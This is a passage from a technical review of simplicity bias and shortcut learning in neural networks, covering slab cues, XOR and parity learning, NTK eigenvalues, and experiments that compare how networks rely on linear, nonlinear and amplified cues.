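where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=10{,}000$, a typical $w_2$ starts at about 1% of $\|\bar w\|$, which gives an average of 0.002, compared with 0.5 for the linear cue. The imbalance then shrinks as the unit learns the linear cue, because a unit with a large positive $w_1$ is active on nearly every positive example, whichever slab it lies in. Once $w_1$ is three times $\|\bar w\|$, the same $w_2$ gives an average of only 0.00002.

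Gradient starvation does not cause this result. The hinge loss has the same slope at every signed logit below 1, and the proof shows that every training example's signed logit stays below 1 throughout the period it covers. Every example therefore keeps its full gradient, but the network still makes little use of the slab cue.

The theorem does not separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of margin, because the linear cue also has the larger margin (1, compared with 0.5 for the slab cue). Shah and colleagues state that the result also holds when the linear cue has a much smaller margin than the slab cue, but their proof covers only a linear cue of ±1. The gradient makes their claim plausible. If the linear cue were ±0.1, its margin would be a fifth of the slab cue's, but its first average would be 0.05, still 25 times the slab cue's.

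The slab cue's average product with the label is zero at any size and margin, but the small imbalance grows with the square of the cue's size. At $d=10{,}000$, a slab cue 16 times as large would start with about the same gradient as a linear cue of ±1. Size can therefore compensate for nonlinearity, at least in the first step.

The number of linear pieces also does not reliably predict the early gradient. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, with labels $+,-,+,-$. This 4-slab cue needs three pieces, one more than a 3-slab cue, yet its average product with the label is −1, so gradient descent responds to it from the first step. Shah and colleagues use 3, 5 and 7 slabs, and this average product is zero for any odd number of slabs placed symmetrically around zero. Their theorem is therefore better evidence about linear correlation with the label than about the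 number of pieces.

Taken literally, the conditions in the proof also require inputs with more than $10^{300}$ coordinates. The proof identifies a mechanism, but the experiments that Shah and colleagues ran with 50 coordinates better indicate what happens at ordinary input sizes.

### Parity, degree and dimension

Parities are a more systematic way to remove linear correlation. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two random ±1 bits, $y=-x_1x_2$, is a parity of degree 2. When the label is a parity of $D$ independent random bits, it has zero correlation with every product of fewer than $D$ bits, but the product of all $D$ bits predicts it perfectly.

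Degree alone does not determine how hard a feature is to learn. XOR and AND of two bits both have degree 2, but a network can start learning AND from the single bits because each has an average product of 0.5 with the label. For XOR, that average is zero, so the single bits don't help.

A rough calculation for XOR shows how degree and ambient dimension combine. The label times $x_1$ equals $-x_2$, so the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on $x_1$ depends on the average of $-x_2$ over the examples on which the unit is active. This average is nonzero only if the unit already responds to $x_2$. When weights are random, each coordinate accounts for about $1/\sqrt d$ of the length of a unit's weight vector, and the average's typical size is $0.4/\sqrt d$, which is 0.04 with 100 coordinates and 0.004 with 10,000.

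For a parity of $D$ bits, the unit must already respond to the other $D-1$ bits, and the average is of order $d^{-(D-1)/2}$. Averaging over $n$ random examples leaves a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting this signal takes about $d^{D-1}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $D$ is the degree of the parity. If hidden units have no offsets, the calculation applies to even $D$, and a two-layer ReLU network cannot represent the parity of three bits.

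This agrees with a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues, described in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023), that stochastic gradient descent needs about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ examples. Here $L$ is the "leap complexity" of the rule, roughly the largest number of new bits that the network has to learn at once. A parity of $D$ bits has a leap of $D$, while a staircase of any degree has a leap of 1 because each term adds only one bit. Kernel methods, including the NTK, need at least on the order of $d^D$ examples, whether or not the rule has easier parts.

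| Rule | Degree | Leap | Examples for kernel methods | Examples for trained networks (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | $d$ | $d$ |
| XOR | 2 | 2 | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| Staircase of three terms | 3 | 1 | $d^3$ | $d$ |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 4 | $d^4$ | $d^3$ |

By these figures, which leave out constants and logarithmic factors, learning XOR at $d=10{,}000$ takes 100 million examples with a kernel method and 10,000 with a trained network.

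With three coordinates, XOR is easy for both. There are eight possible inputs, and 50 random examples include all of them with about 99% probability, so a learner can succeed by memorising them. With 10,000 coordinates, there are 49,995,000 pairs that might determine the label, and the learner will almost never see the same input twice. The rule is still $-x_1x_2$, so calling XOR hard or easy means little without giving the number of coordinates.

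### How eigenvalues shrink with degree

The greater difficulty for kernel methods follows from how the NTK ranks functions. On independent random bits, its eigenfunctions are the single bits and their products. The NTK is symmetric across coordinates, so all products of the same degree share one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, the kernel's value for an input paired with itself. With 100 coordinates, there are 100 single bits, 4,950 pairs and 3,921,225 sets of four, so each product of four bits can have only a tiny share of that total.

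The eigenvalues themselves depend on the network. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give the kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. Divided by the lengths of the two inputs, it is

$$\kappa(u)=\frac1\pi\left(2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\right),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between them. On random bits, this formula gives an eigenvalue of exactly $1/d$ for a single bit and about $0.95/d^2$ for a pair when $d$ is large.

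| Coordinates $d$ | Eigenvalue of one bit | Eigenvalue of an XOR pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000096 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | About $10^{-8}$ | About 10,500 |

In gradient starvation theory, degree and ambient dimension affect a feature's strength through the kernel's eigenvalues. With many training examples, the squared strength of a kernel feature is approximately its eigenvalue times the number of examples. At $d=100$, a single bit is therefore about ten times as strong as an XOR pair, even though both take values of ±1. The gap between features of different degree grows with the ambient dimension.

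The calculation assumes independent bits, so it does not directly apply to a task where one bit is a shortcut for an XOR label.

### How a trained network finds XOR

Glasgow proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn XOR from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Standard mini-batch gradient descent trains both layers together on a loss proportional to cross-entropy, with new examples at each step. Four hidden units are enough to represent the rule, since $-x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\right)$ and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The hard part is finding the two relevant coordinates among $d$.

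At the start, the network's output is close to zero, and the hidden units develop almost independently. The useful direction is $x_1-x_2$ for units with a positive output weight and $x_1+x_2$ for units with a negative one. The gradient for the weight on $x_1$ is proportional to the weight on $x_2$, and vice versa, so the component in the useful direction grows exponentially. This component starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ of the size of the unit's weight vector and has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which takes a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. Going from 100 coordinates to 10,000 therefore doubles the number of steps.

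Only some hidden units need to learn the useful direction. When a unit learns it, its output weight grows, which makes its first-layer weights grow faster, and these in turn increase the output weight. A small fraction of the units can therefore come to dominate the output. This feedback requires training both layers at once, so it can't occur in the setting of Shah and colleagues' theorem, where the output weights are fixed.

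The factors omitted from a bound stated "up to logarithmic factors" can be large at practical sizes. Glasgow's theorem doesn't specify the power of the logarithm, and at $d=10{,}000$ the fifth power of $\log d$, for example, is about 66,000, which is larger than $d$. The advantage over kernel methods is therefore certain only when the input dimension is large enough.

The number of examples needed also depends on the learning method. Someone who knew that the label was the XOR of two coordinates could check every pair, and about 35 random examples would nearly always rule out all the wrong pairs. Glasgow's network is trained without that information. Its training would proceed the same way if the inputs were rotated, and any method with this property needs about $d$ examples.

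By these estimates, a trained network needs about $d$ examples to learn either XOR or a single bit. The number of examples needed to learn each cue alone therefore cannot explain why a network would prefer the single bit, so an explanation must consider what happens when both cues are present.

### A linear shortcut and an XOR core cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a shortcut to Glasgow's task. The label is still $-x_1x_2$, but a third bit, $x_3$, now agrees with it on a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples. The remaining $d-3$ bits are random. When $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut predicts 90% of the labels correctly and has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is correlated with the label on its own, but their XOR predicts every label.

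This design removes several rival explanations. All bits have the same size, and the XOR cue occupies two coordinates while the shortcut occupies one. A boundary along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$ has a margin of 1, as large as the shortcut's would be if it never failed. XOR is also more predictive. The shortcut's only advantage is the lower degree of its rule, unless we define signal magnitude as the difference between class averages. XOR has no such difference, so that definition already favours linear features.

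In the first step, the average that determines the update to the shortcut's weight is about 0.4 at $\lambda=0.1$, because a unit is active on about half the examples and the correlation is 0.8. The average for each XOR bit is about $0.4/\sqrt d$. The shortcut's initial gradient is therefore 10 times as large as each XOR bit's when $d=100$ and 100 times as large when $d=10{,}000$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases, using $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\theta$ for the initial size of the weights:

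| Phase | Approximate number of steps | Shortcut | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}}$ | Its weight takes the same sign as the output weight in every hidden unit | Barely changes |
| Ib | $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\log d$ | Grows exponentially and determines almost every prediction | Grows at a similar relative rate from a much smaller start |
| II | $\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\frac1\theta\right)$ | Continues to grow, but more slowly | Growth is suppressed |

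Phase Ia is needed because a unit with a positive output weight may start with a negative weight on $x_3$. Gradient descent increases the weight on $x_3$ until it crosses zero, which takes about five steps for a typical weight when $d=100$ and $\eta=0.05$.

During Phase Ib, the shortcut and XOR components both grow geometrically, and the shortcut does not yet slow XOR's growth. But each update to the shortcut weight also includes a constant push of order $\eta\theta$, while the corresponding push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. By the end of this phase, the sign of the output matches $x_3$ on nearly all inputs, so the network already misclassifies nearly all the exceptions.

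In Phase II, the shortcut interferes with learning XOR. The signed logit is close to some value $\bar\gamma$ on examples that follow the shortcut and to $-\bar\gamma$ on the exceptions. As $\bar\gamma$ rises, the gradient from the examples that follow the shortcut shrinks roughly as $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, as in gradient starvation. Hidden units with a large weight on $x_3$ also turn on or off almost regardless of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they receive little gradient that would distinguish the XOR patterns.

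Starvation therefore helps explain why XOR stays behind in this model, but not the shortcut's early lead. The shortcut already dominated before the confident examples lost their influence, because it was linearly correlated with the label and the number of coordinates was large.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, shows that at the end of Phase II, with high probability, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on exceptions as $d$ grows. If the initial weights are very small, training lasts about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, which matches the time Glasgow's network takes to learn XOR alone. If they are larger, the theorem covers a period shorter by a factor of $\log\log d$. The very small initial weights require batches that grow as a higher power of $d$, so the network is trained on far more data than Glasgow's and still follows the shortcut.

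The theorem requires $\lambda$, the fraction of exceptions, to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. Only Phase II needs this assumption. The shortcut weights keep growing until the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability. At $\lambda=0.1$, this happens at a signed logit of $\log 9\approx2.2$, where the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The gradients from the 90% of examples that follow the shortcut and the 10% that contradict it then cancel.

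These pushes do not cancel for XOR, which predicts the correct label in both groups. Learning of XOR is driven by the average probability given to the wrong class, which is then $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, compared with 0.5 at the start. At an exception rate of 0.1%, the average at the corresponding point is 0.002. Assuming that exceptions vanish therefore removes almost all of the gradient that could correct the network. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that a network can eventually learn XOR when the exception rate stays constant.

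The assumption also limits what the theorem shows about predictivity. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the shortcut comes to predict nearly every label, so the network loses little accuracy on the training distribution even though it fails completely on a group of examples that has almost disappeared from the data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same phases in a moderate-sized simulation. They trained a network with ten hidden units on inputs with 100 coordinates, using $\lambda=0.1$, $\eta=0.05$, $\theta=0.01$ and 5,000 new examples per step. Some shortcut weights first changed sign. The shortcut weights then grew exponentially and levelled off, while the XOR components remained small.

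This run lies well outside the theorem's conditions, which, read as ordinary inequalities at $d=100$, require more than 2,000 hidden units and more than nine billion examples per batch. The simulation suggests that the mechanism does not depend on such extreme settings, but it is a single displayed run on the same kind of data, with one shortcut and one core cue. The proof depends on the inputs being bits, and LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that more than two layers, or repeated use of the same examples, would require new techniques.

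### Low-dimensional dependence

"Dimension" has a different meaning in the work of Morwani and colleagues. They define simplicity bias by how many directions of the input a trained network depends on. Let $P$ be a projection onto $k$ directions, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and let $P_\perp$ be the projection onto all the others. A network $f$ has low-dimensional simplicity bias if

$$f(Px^{(1)}+P_\perp x^{(2)})\approx f(x^{(1)})$$

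for any two inputs $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$, and if a separate network trained only on $P_\perp x$ is also accurate. The first condition means that replacing everything outside the $k$ directions hardly changes the output. The second means that the network has ignored something useful.

The number $k$ describes the trained network, not how difficult a cue is. If a network trained on Shah and colleagues' data relied only on the slab cue, it would depend on a single direction, and the other directions would still predict the label perfectly. The network would therefore meet the definition, even though the slab cue is more complex than the linear one.

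The number $k$ also differs from footprint and ambient dimension. The average brightness of a patch uses thousands of pixels but is a single direction. A two-class linear classifier also depends on only one direction, even if it adds up 100 noisy cues. For such classifiers, the first condition always holds, so only the second can reveal neglect.

Morwani and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of data, the one direction the network depends on is the linear cue. The coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate separates the classes linearly, with a margin of $\gamma$, and at least one other separates them nonlinearly. The other coordinates can all be 0 in negative examples and −1 or +1 in positive ones, as in a 3-slab cue. Theorem 4.1 applies to an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network whose first-layer weights change during training. If training converges, some technical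 conditions hold, and $\gamma\ge1$, the final network depends only on the linear coordinate, however many nonlinear cues there are.

This theorem concerns the endpoint of training, and its proof builds on an earlier result that such networks converge to a maximum-margin classifier. The condition $\gamma\ge1$ requires the linear cue to be at least as large as the ±1 values of the others, but in the argument from early gradients, the linear cue has a lead even at ±0.1. Morwani and colleagues also study the kernel regime, using simpler data with fixed values. There they require $\gamma\ge7$ and a large number of coordinates, and prove only that the predicted class depends on the linear cue. Both thresholds are sufficient conditions, so their difference does not show that a network in the kernel regime needs a larger linear cue.

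To test whether a network trained on images relies on only a few directions in its input, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. They then kept each image's components along the main directions of the first-layer weights and swapped the rest between images. The table gives results for networks initialised so that the first-layer weights change during training. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the last row is the task that pairs digits with vehicles.

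| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

A few directions out of 2,048 thus account for most of each network's decision. A linear classifier would pass the same test with one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten, so these small numbers alone are little evidence of which cues were easy for the networks to learn. Morwani and colleagues got a more informative result by removing the first network's directions and training a second network on the remainder. On the two-class version of Imagenette and on Waterbirds, the second network's decision boundary was visibly less linear, as one would expect if the first network had used the more linear cues.

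## Experiments that change one property at a time

The theorems about feature learning assume very large inputs, infinitely wide networks or carefully scaled starting weights. Experimenters can avoid these assumptions by training ordinary networks on artificial data with several cues and recording which cues the networks' answers follow.

### Slabs with equal margins

Shah and colleagues tested nonlinearity on inputs with 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to determine the label. Linear coordinates allow a margin of 0.1. Slab coordinates allow the same margin because they have 5 or 7 slabs between −1 and 1, with gaps of 0.2. Before training, Shah and colleagues rotated the inputs at random, which spread the information in each original coordinate over all 50 new ones.

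They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, then scrambled either the simplest cue or all the other cues in the test data. The table gives the resulting AUC, which measures how well the logits separate the classes. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. The last row is the task with stacked digits and vehicles.

| Simplest cue | Other cues | AUC with simplest cue scrambled | AUC with all other cues scrambled |
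|---|---|---|---|
| One linear cue | 49 cues with 5 slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One cue with 5 slabs | 49 cues with 7 slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Even with 249 complex cues and one simple cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the simple one. A classifier that combined all 250 cues could have a margin of about $0.1\sqrt{250}=1.6$ in the input space, 16 times the margin possible with the simple cue alone. The training sets were large enough for the networks to learn the complex cues, since the networks reached 100% accuracy from those cues when the simple one was removed.

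In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the slab cue's disadvantage grows with the ambient dimension, but in their experiments the preference for a linear cue over a 7-slab cue was just as complete in two dimensions as in ten. The preference also persisted when they changed the activation function or the optimiser, added dropout, or multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10.

Comparing 5 slabs with 7 isolates nonlinearity better than comparing a linear cue with slabs, because the linear cue also has a larger average squared value (0.37, compared with 0.20 for either slab cue) and is the only one whose average differs between the two classes. Shah and colleagues chose how often each slab occurs so that both classes have the same variance. As a result, neither a slab cue nor its square is correlated with the label, so a network cannot start learning either slab cue by fitting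 a straight line or a parabola.

Even so, the two slab cues differ in more than the number of pieces. For both, the fourth power is the lowest power of the cue that correlates with the label, but the average product of the label and the fourth power is 3.8 times as large for the 5-slab cue because its slabs are further apart. The networks could prefer 5 slabs because of this stronger early signal rather than the number of pieces. This design cannot separate the two explanations, because keeping the range and the gaps equal makes the slabs narrower as their number rises.

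The preference also depends on the network's starting point. Shah and colleagues took a network already trained on 7-slab cues, replaced a cue it did not use with a linear one, and continued training. The network still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear cue. When they started from weights halfway between this network and a random one, the trained network relied only on the linear cue. Both runs used the same data, so the cues' properties alone cannot fully determine which cues a network uses.

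### Nonlinearity against margin and predictivity

Experiments with equal margins can't show whether a larger margin could make up for a more complex rule. Shah and colleagues tested this using ten 5-slab cues with a margin parameter of 0.05 and ten 7-slab cues with a margin parameter of 0.15. They used adversarial training, which changes each training input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This directly rewards a large margin in the input space, so it should favour the 7-slab cues.

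The networks used only the 5-slab cues. A network with 1,000 hidden units per layer learned to resist changes of length up to 0.25, which is possible with the 5-slab cues alone. Beyond a length of 0.30, a robust classifier would have needed the 7-slab cues too, but training failed and the networks did no better than guessing. The experiment shows that a threefold advantage in margin did not outweigh two extra slabs, but not what the networks would have used if training had succeeded beyond 0.30.

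Shah and colleagues then made the simple, linear cue less predictive by adding 10% noise, so that it was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 cues had 7 slabs and predicted every label correctly. The researchers trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and chose the best of 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network.

Test accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 94.9%, and scrambling the linear cue reduced it to about 50%. Training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, above the 95% achievable with the linear cue alone. The networks had therefore memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 cues that would have explained them. This counts as over-reliance because an optimal classifier would have ignored the linear cue and made no errors.

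Combining several networks did not correct the errors when one cue was linear. With 50% noise in the linear cue, single networks were 75% accurate, and so were groups of three, five and ten, because every network relied on the same cue and made the same mistakes. When all the cues had 5 slabs, networks with different random starting weights relied on different cues, and combining ten of them raised accuracy by about 20% from a similar starting level. The random starting weights determine which of several equally simple cues a network uses, but they had no visible influence when one cue was linear.

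The results for digits and vehicles also held for other pairs of digits and vehicles, and after adversarial training. That training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but according to Shah and colleagues the networks still ignored the vehicles. (One table in their paper lists an accuracy of about 50% with the vehicles scrambled, which would mean the networks relied on the vehicles, but the column is probably mislabelled.) These checks strengthen the evidence that the networks prefer the digits, but they don't explain why.

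### Amplifying one of two cues

Hermann and colleagues varied signal magnitude while keeping predictivity fixed. Each input had 100 coordinates and was the sum of two random directions, one multiplied by the core cue and the other by the shortcut. The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9, and the two cues had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples with squared error.

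To measure reliance, they gave the trained network a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z_s$ and $z_c$ be the values of the shortcut and the core cue. The reliance score is equivalent to

$$R=\left|\text{average of }\hat y\,\mathrm{sign}(z_s)\right|-\left|\text{average of }\hat y\,\mathrm{sign}(z_c)\right|.$$

The score is 1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core cue. The bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

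When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they over-relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues describe this as availability overriding predictivity, but a positive bias does not necessarily mean that a network follows the shortcut more than the core cue.

Their illustrated example has a bias of 0.53. They do not state its settings alongside the score, but these are probably the ones marked on the same chart, an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85. With these settings, the optimal classifier's reliance score works out at about −0.67, so the network's score would be about −0.14. The network would rely on the shortcut much more than the optimal classifier does, but still slightly less than on the core cue. If both predictivities were 0.9, the optimal score would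 be zero, and the same bias would mean that the network mostly followed the shortcut.

The network's depth and activation function also affect the bias. With the ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. With the ratio at 32 and equal predictivities, two-layer networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than one with linear units. Each comparison used the same data for every network, so amplification alone is not enough to predict the size of the bias.

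Linear networks had relatively little bias because the cues here vary independently to some extent, so only one set of weights fits the data best. Amplifying a cue by a factor of 32 divides its best weight by 32 and leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged. In the earlier example, the noise-free cues of sizes 3 and 1 had no such independent variation, so many sets of weights fit equally well. Gradient descent selected one that favoured the larger cue, so the linear classifier always followed it.

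These experiments do not support gradient starvation as the cause of the bias. The networks were trained with squared error, so the mechanism was absent, yet they still relied more on the larger cue.

### Why footprint acts as magnitude

Copying a cue is one way to amplify it. If the input repeats a cue's value $z$ in $m$ coordinates, as in the pixels of a patch, a rotation can turn the vector $(z,z,\ldots,z)$ into $(\sqrt m\,z,0,\ldots,0)$, a single coordinate $\sqrt m$ times as large. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change, on average, how a fully connected network learns by gradient descent if its initial weights are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. For such a network, copying a cue into 100 coordinates has the same average effect on learning as multiplying it by 10.

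This equivalence requires the copies to share their random variation. If each copy varies independently, the signal still grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but the variation along the signal's direction does not grow, so the noise-to-signal ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Four independent copies of a cue with a predictivity of 0.90 would together have a predictivity of 0.995. A preference for the copied cue could then reflect its higher predictivity.

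Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem in a test with images that each showed a circle and a square at random positions. The colour filling each shape encoded the value of one cue, so a larger shape carried no extra information. They enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to up to 2,000 and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the network's bias towards the circle rose with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

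Hermann and colleagues use the footprint ratio as the amplification ratio. By the calculation above, quadrupling the number of pixels only doubles the signal magnitude, so their image and vector results are on different scales. This does not affect the optimal classifier, because its decisions are the same at any scale.

The square-root rule is also less certain for a convolutional network. ResNet-18 applies the same filters at every position and averages the final responses over the image. If a filter responded equally at every pixel of the circle, its average response would grow in proportion to the number of pixels, not its square root. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies more on a feature that covers more pixels, but not that signal magnitude in the input explains the increase.

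### Nested cues

In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues matched the amplification of the two cues but made the core cue harder to extract by passing it through a fixed random network with several tanh layers before adding it to the input. The shortcut went through only a shallow transformation. The trained networks were biased towards the shortcut, although the core cue still completely determined its part of the input.

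The comparison does not isolate nonlinearity, because deeper nesting can also make a cue harder to decode with a linear classifier. Deeper nesting probably also makes the cue larger, since each tanh layer first multiplies its inputs by 100, which should push most of the deeply nested cue's coordinates close to −1 or 1. The networks relied more on the less deeply nested cue, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain the bias.

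### Degree and correlation strength

Qiu and colleagues studied how a shortcut affects how fast a network learns the core cue. The core cue always determines the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction $\rho$ of examples, called its predictivity. Both cues are parities or both are staircases, and the sign of a staircase's sum gives its label. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on new examples at every step, and counted the epochs until its correlation with the core cue reached 0.95 on data where the two cues were unrelated.

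Shortcuts slowed learning of the core cue more when they had a lower degree or were more predictive. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue caused some delay. Increasing predictivity had little effect up to a certain level, but above that level the delay rose sharply.

Their analysis of parities helps explain both patterns. For suitably initialised hidden units, the shortcut's first gradient exceeds the core cue's by a factor of roughly

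$$(2\rho-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2},$$

where $c$ and $s$ are the degrees of the core cue and the shortcut and $n$ is the number of input bits. With 50 bits, degrees of 10 and 4, and $\rho=0.9$, this factor is about 100,000. Once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's reliability, as in the XOR model, the gradient for the core cue is only $4\rho(1-\rho)$ times as large as it would be without the correlation.

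The reduction is 4% at a predictivity of 0.6, 25% at 0.75, 64% at 0.9 and 96% at 0.99. It doesn't depend on the shortcut's degree, so a simpler shortcut does more harm only because the reduction starts earlier. The steep fall near $\rho=1$ also fits the sudden increase in delay. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the delay may also increase because the shortcut's initial gradient overtakes the core cue's. When the degrees are far apart, though, according to the formula this happens barely above $\rho=0.5$, which is much too low to explain a delay that appears only at high predictivity.

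With staircases, the network learned parts of both cues at the same time, because the first terms of a complex staircase are as simple as those of an easy one. Some remedies for shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcut first. They train the network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight. On staircases of degree 7 and 14, the overlap between the inferred and actual exceptions (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) stayed below 0.5, and the extra weight did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

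Even when the shortcut agreed with 99% of labels, the network eventually fitted the core cue perfectly. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the slabs, although the linear cue failed on 5% of examples. The supply of data may account for much of the difference. Shah and colleagues' networks could memorise the exceptions in a fixed set of 40,000 examples, while a network that always sees new examples can get exceptions right only by learning a rule that covers them.

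The networks learned to represent the core cue and the shortcut in separate groups of hidden units. When the shortcut was highly predictive, its units kept their weights long after the network began using the core cue. At a predictivity of about 0.6, these weights shrank as the network came to rely on the core cue. How much a network appears to rely on the shortcut could therefore depend on when training stops, even with the same data.

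### Parities in two architectures

Paren compared multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, with transformers, the architecture behind language models. The cues were the parities of hidden bits described earlier, and flipping some labels made the cues less predictive. Both models had three layers or blocks. The MLP received all the bits at once, and the transformer received them as a sequence.

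The transformers handled noisy cues better than the MLPs did, but they did poorly on long parities, even when these were highly predictive and data were plentiful. The MLPs improved steadily on complex cues as the training set grew. These results suggest that a transformer is more likely than an MLP to keep relying on a short noisy parity when it competes with a long reliable one.

Architecture may not be the only cause. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It also trained with weight decay and dropout, which the MLP did not use, and with gradient clipping and a lower learning rate. Weight decay and dropout both discourage memorisation, so they could account for some of the transformer's resistance to noise. Paren chose the sizes so that both models would succeed on some parities and fail on others, which makes the patterns visible but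 doesn't show what causes them.

The trained transformers had trouble with long parities because they learned slowly, not because of a basic limitation of transformers. With a fixed number of training steps, giving them more distinct examples could even lower their final accuracy, and their accuracy on the training set stayed low too. Paren cites a theoretical result that one attention head, the component a transformer uses to select parts of its input, can efficiently find the relevant bits when an MLP with as many parameters cannot.

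In one comparison, Paren doubled the transformer's width setting and training steps and increased the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, but the transformer did worse. The smaller run made about 320 passes through its data, and the larger one made about 21. When Paren kept the number of passes constant, more data allowed the transformers to learn longer parities, although they still learned partly mastered ones more slowly. A study that varies the size of the training set therefore has to specify whether it holds the number of steps or passes fixed.

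### Description length and the size of the training set

Marty and colleagues predict that more data will change which cue a network uses. Let $L$ be the length of a rule in bits and $D$ the extra bits it costs per example. Their ideal learner gives up a simple rule A for a more complex and more accurate rule B when the number of training examples reaches

$$N^*=\frac{L(B)-L(A)}{D(A)-D(B)}.$$

The test uses images of coloured digits from several sources, labelled by whether the digit is above or below 5. Colour is a simple shortcut, and the digit's shape is the core cue. A network that has memorised the banks of patterns can identify an image's source from the watermark in the rightmost column of pixels.

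Suppose the colour rule takes 200 bits and needs 0.4 extra bits per example, the shape rule takes 2,000 bits and needs 0.1, and a rule that also uses the watermarks takes 20,000 bits and needs none. The learner switches from colour to shape at 6,000 examples and starts using the watermarks at 180,000. If the test images come from a new source, more data therefore makes the learner more robust at first and less robust later. Making colour less reliable makes the first switch happen earlier. If colour needed 0.7 extra bits per example, the switch would happen at 3,000 examples.

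Marty and colleagues report that neural networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the ideal learner. The researchers could vary complexity without changing other obvious properties, because a larger bank of watermarks takes up no more pixels and separate settings control how well each cue predicts the label. But a larger bank also makes the rule less linear. A linear rule on a column of 28 pixels can usually separate two sets of random patterns only if they contain fewer than about 60 patterns in total.

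Description length also depends on the system that produces the description. Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which adds up a learner's loss on each new example, measured before it trains on that example, then subtracts the loss that remains once it has learned the rule. A rule is short by this measure if the learner picks it up from few examples. Like defining "easy" as "learned first", this definition can help predict which cue a network will use but can't explain why.

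In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the noisy linear cue is uninformative about the label in a tenth of the examples. A learner that relies on it therefore needs at least 0.1 bits per example to encode the labels, or 4,000 bits over the training set. A 7-slab rule has six thresholds instead of one, so at 10 bits per threshold its description is only 50 bits longer. An ideal learner using this description language would switch to the slab rule after about 500 examples, but the networks had not switched with 40,000.

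A learner-specific description length could still fit this result. A network that cannot predict anything from the slabs until it has seen 10,000 examples would need about 10,000 bits to learn them, more than the 4,000 bits it would save. We can tell whether the description-length account agrees with the slab experiments only by measuring how many bits the networks themselves need to learn the slabs, which counting thresholds does not show.

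### Which properties each design separates

The amplification experiment best separates signal magnitude from the other properties. Its two classes overlap, so no classifier has a positive margin. None of the experiments isolates the noise-to-signal ratio or linear decodability, and they vary margin only in competition with nonlinearity.

| Design | Property varied | Kept equal | Also changes or differs |
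|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cue or slabs (Shah and colleagues) | Degree of nonlinearity | Margin, range, predictivity | Signal magnitude, linear decodability |
| 5 or 7 slabs (Shah and colleagues) | Degree of nonlinearity | Margin, range, variance, predictivity | Width and spacing of slabs |
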